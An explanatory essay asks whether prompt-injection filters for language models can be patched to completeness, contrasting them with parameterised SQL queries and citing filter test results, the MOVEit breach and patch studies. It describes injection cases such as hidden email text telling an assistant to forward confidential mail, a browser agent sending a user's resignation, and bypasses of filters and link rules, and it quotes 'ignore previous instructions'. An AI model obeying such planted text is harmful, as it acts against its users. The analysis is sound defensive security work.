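# Can defences for large language models that fail in rare cases be patched until they never fail?

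## What is the disagreement about?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text. The attacker hides instructions in text the software will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a command into a form and the database runs it instead of treating it as ordinary text.

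In June 2025 he published a short note on how good a defence against it has to be. Whenever the subject comes up online, Willison (2025) reported, somebody argues that a mitigation which works 99% of the time is still worthwhile, because no security fix is certain to work. He thinks the stated reason is false. His reply goes roughly like this:

1. At least one security fix is certain to work. A developer who uses parameterised queries (database commands whose structure is fixed before the user's values arrive) has complete protection against SQL injection.
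2. Developers make mistakes in applying it. When someone reports a mistake, the developer corrects it and protection is complete again.
3. If the measures against SQL injection had been only 99% effective, nothing people do online with a relational database would be safe.
4. So it is reasonable to want a fix that works every time, provided someone applies it correctly.

One working example is enough to refute the claim that no fix is certain. It doesn't show that a similar fix exists for prompt injection, and Willison doesn't say that one does. It also doesn't settle whether a 99% defence is worth having when nothing better is available, which is presumably what his opponents care about. On that question, the note has only the remark about databases, with little argument to support it.

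Willison made this argument in an older post, *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), written in the same month that he named the attack. People were already proposing to run a second model over incoming text to spot injections, or over the output to see whether one had worked. Willison objected that text which attacks the first model can also target the second. He also objected to judging defences by percentages, because attackers search for gaps and will find even a 1% gap.

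The post also makes a claim about what can be known. When a developer's mistake lets an SQL injection through, the fix is obvious and certain to work. A developer who patches a hole with more AI has "no way of knowing" whether the patch is "100% reliable", because nobody, including the companies that train the models, fully understands what the models can do. A patched filter might stop every attack anyone will ever write, but nobody could establish that it does. A long run without a break-in could count against the post's prediction that attackers will find the gap, but not against this claim about knowledge.

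For some applications, Willison wrote, "maybe 95% effective mitigations are good enough". If a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer, little has gone wrong. He also thought that some applications might need a person to approve dangerous actions, and that some systems perhaps should not exist until there is a robust solution. In a later essay, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he was harsher about vendors who advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, writing that in web application security this is "very much a failing grade". The two remarks are compatible if the acceptable failure rate depends on what an attacker gains from a single success.

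### An assistant that reads email

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to go through her recent email and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like an enquiry from a supplier, but it also contains white text that she can't see and the assistant can read. This text instructs the assistant to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in its November 2025 account of the defences in its browser extension.

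The assistant might obey instructions in an email because an LLM receives the user's request and the text of the emails as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that nothing inside the model marks one stretch of text as instructions and another as data.

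The model needs other software to forward an email. It usually writes a line in an agreed format, and ordinary code detects the line and carries out the action, as Willison describes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). An attacker who gets the model to write the right line can therefore use whatever tools the user has given the assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports a case from the company's own testing of its browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

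A common defence is a learned filter, a model trained to label inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. It can screen the emails as they reach the assistant, or compare each action the assistant is about to take with what the user asked for. Anthropic's browser extension does both, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Such a filter learns its rule from examples, and the rule can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful item that the filter lets through, such as the supplier's email. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks, such as a computer security newsletter that quotes an example of an attack. In 2022 Willison complained that a translation tool with a filter in front of it could not translate his own post on prompt injection.

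Something similar happened in 2026, when Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant and try to extract a secret from it. In his account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, the secret never leaked, but the assistant started skipping emails as probable injections after a few hundred attacks, and he had to restart it several times. The assistant's own model labelled the emails, without a separate filter.

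A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker is usually the user, who might try to talk the email assistant into explaining how to make a poison. Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a developer's trusted prompt to be joined to untrusted text, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Usage is not settled, and the security company Pillar Security notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two standard catalogues of security threats, both classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

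Willison drew his comparison with SQL for prompt injection, and applying it to jailbreaks needs further argument. With an email assistant, somebody could in principle enforce a boundary between what the user asked for and what strangers wrote to her. A jailbreak offers no such boundary, because the request itself is the problem and something has to judge what it means.

### What "100%" refers to

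Willison's 100% means that parameterised queries, when used correctly, stop SQL injection whatever the attacker sends. This is a guarantee, a property that holds for every possible input under stated assumptions. The assumption here is that developers use the queries correctly, and the guarantee does not show how many of them do.

A deployed system is 100% safe only if no mistakes remain in it, and in this sense the people Willison was answering have a point. David C recounts that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. He now calls the attack rare on websites, though the security firm Malwarebytes notes that it still occurs 27 years after the first documented exploit. None of this is a defect in the method. But Willison blurs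 the distinction between method and system a little when he says that correcting a reported mistake puts him "back up to 100%". The correction restores only the reported query, and the application as a whole is back at 100% only if no other query contains a mistake.

People also say "100%" when a defence has blocked every attack in a test. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test against a given attacker, and it can change a lot when the attacker changes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 with improved filters, against an attacker allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. By 2026 its newer models had reached 0% on that line of testing, even with the filters off, and the company retired the test as too easy. Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, had a rate of 16.7%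 on Anthropic's replacement test, which used stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic also changed some model settings and the grading between the two tests, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

| What "100%" describes | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The method | It stops every possible input when used correctly | Whether people use it correctly |
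| The deployed system | No mistakes remain in it | How anyone would know |
| The test | Every attack that was tried failed | Attacks that nobody tried |

People can easily talk past each other here. One person says that no fix is 100%, thinking of real systems and the people who build them. Willison replies that parameterised queries are, thinking of the method. Both statements are true, but they are about different things. Someone then presents a filter with a perfect test score as though it met Willison's demand. Press coverage can also treat a perfect score as evidence of a complete fix. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios.

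A fuller example comes from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its programming assistant. In this mode, a learned filter approves or blocks the assistant's actions in place of the user. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against three recent models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The same announcement included a different test, built on clearly dangerous commands, in which auto mode would have blocked 89%. Willison wrote on his blog that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but asked for more independent confirmation.

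Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison accepted a reader's point that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never mistook an attacker's instructions for the user's. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result of the 720 attempts, but it shows that a perfect score against one kind of attack is weak evidence that the whole product is secure.

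Test results still have some value. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about Irarrázaval's challenge, 6,000 attempts had failed, and he took this as a sign that the laboratories' training was making these attacks much harder. He added that the result "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and that he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

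### The main positions

Willison demands a guarantee, at least where a successful attack would do serious harm, and he looks for it in ordinary code outside the model. In June 2026 he praised a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that could carry a user's data out. No AI system evaluates the restriction, so an attacker can't get past it by persuading one. In March 2026 he said he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI "since they're non-deterministic by nature". This seems a weaker reason than the one he gave in 2022, that nobody can check such protections for all inputs. A filter could give the same answer to the same input every time and still be wrong about inputs nobody has tried.

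Fixed rules can also have holes. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude despite a rule limiting which web addresses it could open. The rule had allowed a kind of link that made this possible, and Anthropic closed the hole by no longer allowing Claude to open such links.

David C argues that organisations should accept that some risk will remain, and manage it by limiting what an attacker could do through the model and watching for signs of attack. An LLM may be the wrong tool for a system if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

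OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep improving the models and their learned filters until successful attacks are rare and difficult. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved, and aims to keep making attacks harder. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that even a 1% success rate for attacks "still represents meaningful risk".

These positions overlap more than the arguments online suggest. David C also prefers limits enforced outside the model, and OpenAI built Lockdown Mode. Neither company claims that its filters are guaranteed to work. In practice, the dispute is over what people can safely connect to an LLM in the meantime, such as whether an assistant that reads email from strangers should also be able to send email if it relies on a filter that has rarely failed so far.

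## Why does fixing a reported mistake restore full protection against SQL injection?

A login page is enough to show how the attack and its repair work. The visitor types a name and a password, and the program asks a database whether any user has both. Programs put such questions in SQL, the usual language for databases that keep their contents in tables. For a user called Tom the question might look like this:

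```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' AND password = 'rosebud'
```

If the database finds a matching row, the program logs the visitor in as Tom. (A real site would store a scrambled form of the password, but the attack below doesn't depend on that.)

### One query, written twice

The obvious way to produce this command is to join pieces of text. The developer writes the fixed parts, and the program drops whatever the visitor typed into the gaps. Now suppose a visitor who doesn't know Tom's password enters `x` as the password and `tom' or '1'='1` as the name, a string that appears in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.) The program sends the database this:

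```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1' AND password = 'x'
```

The database receives only text and uses the punctuation to determine its structure. One quote mark opens a value and the next closes it, so the quote that the visitor typed after `tom` ends the name early. The word `or` then falls outside the quotes, where the database treats it as part of the command. SQL groups AND before OR, so a row now matches if its name is Tom, or if 1 equals 1 and its password is "x". Tom's row matches by name, whatever his password is, and the visitor is logged in.

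The developer intended the command to make two comparisons that both had to be true. The visitor changed it to make three, with an "or" among them. No component malfunctioned, since the database correctly carried out the command it received.

With a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with placeholders:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The database reads this first and fixes the structure as two comparisons that must both be true. The program then sends the two values, and the database compares each one with the contents of a column, never reading it as SQL. If the visitor tries the same trick, the database looks for a user whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`, who presumably doesn't exist.

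Let *v* be what the visitor types and *S(v)* the structure of the resulting database command. The developer wants *S(v)* to be the same for every *v*. When the program builds the command by joining text, this holds for most names but fails for some, including innocent ones like O'Brien, which will probably cause an error message. When the developer uses placeholders, the database fixes *S* before it receives *v*, so *S* can't depend on *v*. This proof covers every possible input, so nobody has to list the attacks, and trying a thousand of them on the finished page would add very little.

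### What makes the repair complete

Suppose somebody reports the login page, and the developer replaces the first version of the query with the second. Willison holds that this brings protection back to 100%. For the reported query he seems to be right, and his claim depends on four conditions that he doesn't spell out:

1. The correct state has a specification. The user's text must not affect the structure of the command. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, once had this idea in its name for the flaw. A mailing-list post of December 2025 by a contributor who signs as Joe gives it as "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure".
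2. The mistake has a location. Some line of code joins the visitor's text to the command, and the developer can point to it.
3. The fix covers every input at that location. The person who reported the flaw may have tried a single string, but the repair also stops strings that nobody has thought of yet.
4. Similar mistakes look similar in the code, so people can search for them without waiting for more reports.

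A developer can lose the third of these by choosing the wrong repair. One traditional alternative is escaping, in which the program marks each quote in the visitor's text so that the database won't take it for the end of a value. Perfect escaping would also keep the query's structure fixed, but somebody would have to anticipate everything that a particular database might treat as special. OWASP strongly discourages escaping, calls it frail, and says it can't guarantee that escaping will prevent every injection. A developer who responds to a report by improving the escaping blocks the reported string and perhaps many others, but has no good way of telling which attacks would still work.

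So when Willison talks about fixing the mistake, he must mean replacing the way the program builds the command. That repair is complete, whereas blocking only the string in the bug report may leave other injections possible. This difference exists in SQL even without a language model.

*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software company executives from the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, is mainly about the possibility of searching code for the flaw. The two agencies say that a simple code review would reveal how common the flaw is in a product. They also want companies to give developers libraries that make the safe way of writing a query the default, and to check every proposed code change before it goes in. They criticise the alternative of cleaning up input as brittle, hard to enforce at scale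 and often possible to bypass.

### Where the guarantee needs more care

A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for part of a command's structure. Suppose a staff directory lets visitors sort by name or salary, in ascending or descending order. The database needs the column and direction to determine the command's structure, so placeholders can't supply them. OWASP recommends using the visitor's input to select from pieces of SQL that the developer has already written. In its example, the program converts the requested sort order to true or false, then adds `ASC` or `DESC` itself. For table names, the program accepts only those on a permitted list.

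The visitor's text still never enters the command. The guarantee is slightly different, because the command's structure can vary, but only among versions that the developer wrote. The directory can be sorted by two columns in two directions, so a reviewer can read all four possible commands. OWASP still considers a table name chosen by the user a symptom of poor design, and would prefer a full rewrite if there is time.

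A developer who finds that placeholders don't work for a column name may go back to joining text for that part of the query, which could make it vulnerable to injection again.

The same mistake can occur inside a stored procedure, which is a piece of SQL code that sits in the database and that the application calls by name. The application may correctly pass the visitor's text to the procedure as a parameter. But if the procedure then joins that text into a new command and runs it, the visitor can still inject SQL, and somebody who reviews only the application will see nothing wrong. OWASP says that developers don't usually write procedures this way, but it tells auditors of Microsoft's SQL Server to look for `sp_execute`, `execute` and `exec`, which can indicate such code. Nobody used a parameter in the inner command, so the method itself hasn't failed, but the rule that every query uses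 parameters has to include the queries that the database's own code builds.

Bugs in the database driver, the library that carries commands from the program to the database, are harder to deal with. The proof above depends on the driver keeping the command and the values apart. A driver could instead receive them separately but then join them, escaping the values as it does so. A bug in that escaping would allow injection even through correctly written queries. The guarantee therefore depends on a driver and a database that work as documented, as well as a careful developer. Such a bug would at least be in one place, and fixing it would protect every application that installed the new version.

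The guarantee also covers only SQL injection, so a database that is fully protected from injection can still give away its contents. An attacker can change a value without changing the structure of the command, for example by replacing her own account number in a request with somebody else's. A parameterised query will then fetch the other person's balance, unless the program checks who is asking. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking, lists this as a separate weakness, in 24th place. It does not contradict Willison, whose "100%" refers only to SQL injection.

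### MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer is a Progress Software product that organisations use to exchange files. According to the FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in it on 27 May 2023, and stole data from the databases behind it. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

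Progress announced the flaw on 31 May and had a patch ready within 48 hours of discovering it. If nothing more had happened, this would have been a costly example of the pattern Willison describes, in which a mistake is reported and repaired. Progress Software's *MOVEit Transfer and MOVEit Cloud Vulnerability* (2023) records what happened next, and Burton and Wyre (2023) of the security firm Rapid7 give the details of the July flaws.

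| Date in 2023 | What Progress announced | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | An SQL injection flaw | Cl0p was already exploiting it |
| 9 June | Further flaws, "distinct" from the first | The security firm Huntress helped find them in a code review |
| 15 June | Another SQL injection flaw | A third party had published it |
| 5 July | Two more SQL injection flaws, and one that could crash the application | Progress fixed them in its first regular service pack |

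CISA's *Progress Software Releases Security Advisory for MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability* (2023) describes the flaw of 15 June as privilege escalation. It could still be a SQL injection flaw, since attackers can use SQL injection to escalate their privileges. One of the July flaws was critical, and an attacker could have used it without logging in.

Progress's word "distinct" suggests that the first patch fixed the mistake it was meant to fix, and that the code contained others. The case therefore doesn't undermine Willison's argument about the method. But a customer who installed the first patch and concluded that MOVEit was back at 100% would have been wrong, as she would have been after the second and third patches.

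Within nine days of the first announcement, the code review had found flaws that, as far as Progress could tell, nobody had exploited, though three more SQL injection flaws followed in the space of a month. A review can find similar mistakes, but finding some doesn't prove that it has found them all. The first patch also came days after the thefts began, and a patch can't protect data that has already been stolen.

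Even if a method fully protects every query that uses it correctly, an application can still be vulnerable because developers make mistakes. Suppose an application contains 500 queries, and its developers write each one correctly with a probability of 99.8%, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are correct is 0.998^500, or about 37%. If a reviewer picks one query, finds a mistake in it and corrects it, that query is safe from then on, whatever anyone types. The chance that the other 499 are all correct is still about 37%.

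These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. Developers who joined user text to a command in one place are likely to have done it elsewhere, so one reported mistake is a reason to expect more. This is roughly why CISA and the FBI tell companies to eliminate the whole class of flaw instead of handling it case by case. If an automatic check rejects every change that joins user text to a command, the product's security depends on that check and any exceptions people make to it, rather than on developers being careful in 500 separate places.

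### Patches that miss

The later MOVEit flaws were apparently new mistakes, but a patch can also fail at the spot it was meant to repair. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) collected 25,113 entries from the public register of software flaws (each entry has a CVE number) that link to a patch in open-source code. The researchers read by hand the 1,646 entries that linked to more than one patch. The most common reason for the extra patches was that developers had to apply the same fix to several versions of a program, which is harmless. But in 641 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug.

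The 641 cases are about 2.6% of all entries. This is probably an undercount, because Qi and colleagues could see a follow-up only if somebody had filed it under the same CVE number, and Progress's later flaws all received new numbers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite an earlier estimate of 12%.

In one case that Qi and colleagues describe, a fix was in the right place but failed for some inputs. A Linux file system read a number from disk, and a large enough number could cause an overflow. The developer added a check that rejected anything above a maximum. However, the program could interpret some very large numbers as negative, which put them below the maximum, so the check let them through. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed the variable's type so that it could no longer be negative. A parameterised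 query avoids this kind of error because it doesn't sort values into good and bad ones.

Liu and colleagues studied 26 incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found three common causes. Some developers had treated the symptoms of a crash without understanding its origin. Others had understood the problem but overlooked similar code nearby. For example, one fix covered several file systems but missed one called tmpfs. Others made a new mistake while writing the fix. In one case a developer cleared the same field twice instead of clearing a second field with almost the same name, and nobody corrected the error for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues then used the pattern of known fixes to search for places that other developers had overlooked, and found two more incomplete fixes. This offers some support for the idea that searching works, even in code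 much messier than a database query.

SQL injection has a clear repair, but the ranking in Qi and colleagues' data doesn't show it doing better than other flaws. It is the eighth most common type both among flaws with a single patch and among flaws with several. This is weak evidence, because so many of the extra patches were for other versions of the same program. Still, developers may not apply a complete repair everywhere at the first attempt. Qi and colleagues note that a report often describes only one path of attack, so developers patch that path first and discover the others later.

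They also tested whether seven models trained to recognise vulnerable code could tell an incomplete patch from a complete one, by showing them code from before and after the final fix. Each model got fewer than half of its verdicts right, often because it gave every version of the code the same label. The researchers left out large language models, which might have seen the fixes during training, so the result doesn't apply to them. The task should be easier for SQL injection than for most flaws, since a reviewer can begin by checking whether the code joins user text to a command.

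These studies suggest that parameterised queries are an unusually favourable case. Many patches in ordinary software just add another check, which the programmer hopes will cover every case. Willison's opponents could fairly answer that his example isn't typical of security work.

### Is SQL injection rare now?

Other sources suggest that SQL injection is still a serious problem, although David C calls it rare on websites. CISA and the FBI called it "a persistent class of defect" in 2024, twenty years after MySQL introduced the technique that eliminates it. It came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking, up from third the year before. In *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, a press release from Edgescan, which sells security testing, the company's chief executive says SQL injection is still the number one critical web vulnerability.

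However, GitLab's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) reports that injection fell in OWASP's list of security risks, from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025. That category is broader than SQL injection, though, and a risk can also fall in the list because others have grown.

These statements measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. MITRE bases its ranking on 39,080 CVE records and considers both how common and how severe each weakness is. The records cover reported flaws in products, and a flaw adds a record whether the product is popular or obscure. Edgescan's claim concerns the critical flaws that its own testers find, and SQL injection could lead that list even if most websites had no critical flaws. David C describes how often people come across the problem on websites, but he gives no figure. None of these sources measures the share of websites that are vulnerable,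 so his statement may well be true.

SQL injection looks less prominent when measured by known attacks. For each weakness, MITRE's ranking gives the number of flaws that also appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. SQL injection has four, compared with twenty for a related weakness in which the attacker's text reaches the operating system instead of a database. But even four matter if one is as serious as the MOVEit flaw.

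The figures do show that the software industry has not finished with SQL injection. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes an August 2026 CISA review that lists injection among a few avoidable errors behind a disproportionate share of real attacks. CISA blames this on the culture of software companies rather than technical difficulty. Years of voluntary pledges to improve have achieved less than the agency hoped.

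SQL injection attacks still succeed through queries that don't use parameters or that use them in the wrong place. None of these sources traces the attacks to a weakness in parameterisation itself. The "100%" therefore applies only to correctly parameterised queries, which are safe from injection whatever the visitor types, provided that the driver and the database work as documented. It doesn't extend to the application's other queries.

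## Why might the fixes to a learned filter never be finished?

Suppose a learned filter screens the email assistant's incoming mail, and the supplier's planted email gets through. Somebody reports this, and the developer tries to repair the filter. She has no query to rewrite, so what she can change depends on how the filter classifies emails.

### From a text to a verdict

Many filters are small language models that produce a score instead of a reply. The filter splits the email into tokens and combines them with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce a score between 0 and 1. A line of ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold. If *s(x)* is the score of a text *x* and *t* is the threshold, the filter blocks *x* whenever *s(x)* ≥ *t*.

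A programmer writes the comparison, but *s* is learned from examples. Developers collect texts, label each one harmful or harmless, and run a program that adjusts the parameters little by little until the harmful texts mostly score high and the harmless ones mostly score low. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and many of the harmful texts contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions". A new email with that phrase might score 0.97 and be blocked. Another email that says "your earlier guidance no longer applies" might score 0.2 and get through, although it asks for the same thing.

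A score of 0.2 needn't mean a 20% chance that the email is harmful. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a test in which Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta with 86 million parameters, flagged all three openly worded jailbreaks but none of 19 bundles of files that contained attacks. Each of the 19 bundles scored at least 0.991 for the harmless label, which left at most 0.009 for the harmful label, the only other one. Some of the attacks may not have reached the filter, because the test joined all the files in a bundle and kept only the first 512 tokens.

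### Ways to patch it

The developer's easiest option is to move the threshold. If she lowers it from 0.5 to 0.15, the filter will block the reported email, along with every harmless email that scores between 0.15 and 0.5. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so whenever an attack scores lower than some harmless email, no threshold classifies both correctly. Blocking the attacks on Prompt Guard 2 would have required a threshold below 0.01. Even if the score is informative, a threshold can fail to block attacks reliably, as *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) found for models that sort texts into categories.

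She could also leave the filter alone and add another, so that an email has to pass both. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), adding a filter is much cheaper and easier than retraining the main model, especially when somebody finds a jailbreak after release. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But developers probably train their filters on similar attacks, so the filters would tend to miss the same ones. A second filter also adds false positives, and two filters that each block 1% of harmless email can together block almost 2%.

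Retraining comes closest to a real repair, because it changes *s*. The developer labels the reported email as harmful, perhaps writes some variations on it, adds them all to the training examples and runs the training program again. The new filter may well catch rewordings she never thought of, which is the main advantage of a learned filter over a list of forbidden phrases.

Retraining a filter can also undo earlier repairs. Imagine a crude filter that gives every word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks any email that reaches 3. "Ignore" and "instructions" weigh 2 each and all other words weigh nothing, so the attack "ignore previous instructions" scores 4 and is blocked. Then a customer complains that the filter blocked "please ignore the previous invoice, payment instructions attached", which also scores 4. The developer labels that email harmless and retrains the filter, and both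 weights fall to 1.4. Both emails now score 2.8, so the filter lets through the attack as well as the invoice.

A real filter also takes account of word order and context, so it could tell these two emails apart, and a careful developer would have kept the old attack among the training examples. But a real filter still uses the same parameters to score different emails, so a change that lowers one email's score shifts the scores of others, in ways that nobody can predict by looking at the parameters. After each change, the developer can rerun every attack she has on file to check whether any of them works again. But her file doesn't include attacks that nobody has sent yet, and the new filter may let through some that the old one would have blocked.

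Fixes can also weaken a model's other abilities. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared an ordinary Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to resist injections. Neither version obeyed the injections in one set of emails. But when both were told to flag suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained one only 54.6%.

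### What the repair lacks

The login page could be fixed completely because the mistake was in a specific place, the fix covered every input there, similar mistakes looked alike in the code, and the correct state was specified. A learned filter doesn't fully meet any of these four conditions, though it comes closer to meeting some than others.

An error in a learned filter has no single location. Many parameters together produced the missed email's score, and the same parameters also produced the correct scores of other emails. The developer may guess that the training examples contained too few polite attacks, which is useful, but she still doesn't know which parameters are wrong.

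After retraining, the filter will probably block "your earlier guidance no longer applies" and some similar sentences. David C is wary of any defence that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase the same request in infinitely many ways. He is thinking of something close to a list, and a learned filter should do better than a list. But nobody can say in advance which rewordings it will block, so the developer has to test each one to find out.

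She can try a great many emails, and a program can write them for her. This search will probably find more failures, which she can also train on. But she can't finish it the way a reviewer can finish reading 500 queries, because there is always another possible email to try.

A mathematical proof about the filter would avoid this problem because it wouldn't depend on trying emails. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results that make such proofs look difficult in general. For a common type of neural network, even checking simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. And no finite number of observations can generally certify how a system behaves over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann points out that these worst-case results don't make every restricted case hard. Somebody might still prove something useful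 about a small filter or a narrow property.

But she would need a specification of what to prove. One sentence was enough for SQL, but an example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows how much harder this is for email. A message asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should go ahead if the approval is real, but otherwise the message is an attack. The text can be identical in both cases. A filter that receives only the email will then give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

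To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed some authority, such as a company policy, for what the assistant was to do. They measured how often Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored a randomly chosen email with such a claim higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would achieve 50%, while Prompt Guard achieved 43% and Prompt Guard 2 achieved 59%. The test was difficult by design, since the emails contained none of the vocabulary that these filters learn to detect and the filters could not see what the user had asked for.

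The two researchers conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument, which they call informal, assumes that the assistant cannot check the claim. An assistant that could look up the approval in the company's records would have a proper rule to follow, but the security would then come from the records rather than the filter.

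### The boundary that SQL already had

One could try to avoid filters by giving the LLM itself something like SQL's placeholders, so that it never took the text of an email for an instruction. David C's main argument is that this is so hard because an LLM only ever predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish instructions from data. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Placeholders enforce this distinction, which the engine already makes.

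David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in her CV to approve her for interview, and the model may follow it. Developers can train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data, or try to detect the hidden instruction. He says that all of these defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

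David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a flaw in which someone tricks a program into using its special privileges to do what he isn't allowed to do himself. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently confusable".

This explains quite well why nobody has found the equivalent of a parameterised query for LLMs. It doesn't prove that nobody ever will, and David C only says it's very possible that developers will never fully mitigate the problem. A model could learn to respect the marks around a CV so thoroughly that it never obeyed a line hidden inside it. But that behaviour would be in the model's parameters, and the developer would have the same trouble checking it as she has checking the filter.

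Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email poses a further problem that even a perfect boundary between data and instructions wouldn't solve. The email makes a claim and doesn't need to contain an instruction to do harm, but the assistant is useless if it can't act on claims that turn out to be true.

Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, puts the contrast with ordinary software more bluntly: "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He ran HackAPrompt, a public competition in prompt injection that collected more than 600,000 attacks. Many security companies, he says, sell an automated tester that finds failures in a customer's model and then a learned filter to patch them. The tester always finds something, and in his view the filter doesn't solve the problem. (He isn't a neutral party either, since he sells courses and testing of his own.)

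Schulhoff writes that somebody who patches a bug in her code can be 99.99% sure that it's fixed, while somebody who tries to patch a bug in an AI model can be 99.99% sure that it isn't. The figures are presumably rhetorical. Qi and colleagues' counts of incomplete security patches suggest that 99.99% is far too high for ordinary code. For AI models, a lot depends on what counts as the bug. Retraining can easily stop the exact prompt that was reported from working. Schulhoff must mean the weakness that the prompt exposed, and his pessimism about fixing that seems much more reasonable.

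He also argues that a filter can't be tested against every possible prompt. For a model like GPT-5, the number of possible prompts has a million zeroes, so testing them all would take longer than the age of the universe. That can't be the whole explanation, because a login form also accepts far more strings than anyone could test, yet a parameterised query handles them all safely. The number of inputs is only a problem when nobody has a proof of safety and people have to rely on testing.

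### When correction does come to an end

There are conditions under which fixing mistakes one at a time provably finishes. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that receives one input at a time, answers yes or no, and then finds out whether the answer was correct. He asked how many mistakes it could make in the worst case, over a sequence of any length. The simplest method he analysed is the halving algorithm:

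1. Start with a list of *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct.
2. For each new input, give the answer that most of the remaining rules give.
3. After a mistake, delete every rule that gave the wrong answer.

Each mistake means that at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and removing them cuts the list by at least half. The correct rule is never removed, so at least one rule always remains. After *m* mistakes at most *N*/2ᵐ rules remain, so *N*/2ᵐ is at least one and *m* is at most log₂ *N*. For a million candidates, log₂ *N* is just under 20, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes in total.

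This guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses the inputs and their order. The learner has to change its list only after a mistake, much as a developer patches a filter only after a report. Once the learner has corrected a mistake, it never repeats it, because no rule that would repeat it is still on the list. A retrained filter, however, may repeat mistakes that were corrected earlier.

Now suppose the candidates are all the rules that a filter could represent. A filter with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so the bound is 16 billion mistakes. If somebody reported and corrected one mistake every second, correcting them all could take about 500 years. Even a filter the size of Prompt Guard 2, at 16 bits per parameter, would have a bound of almost 1.4 billion mistakes.

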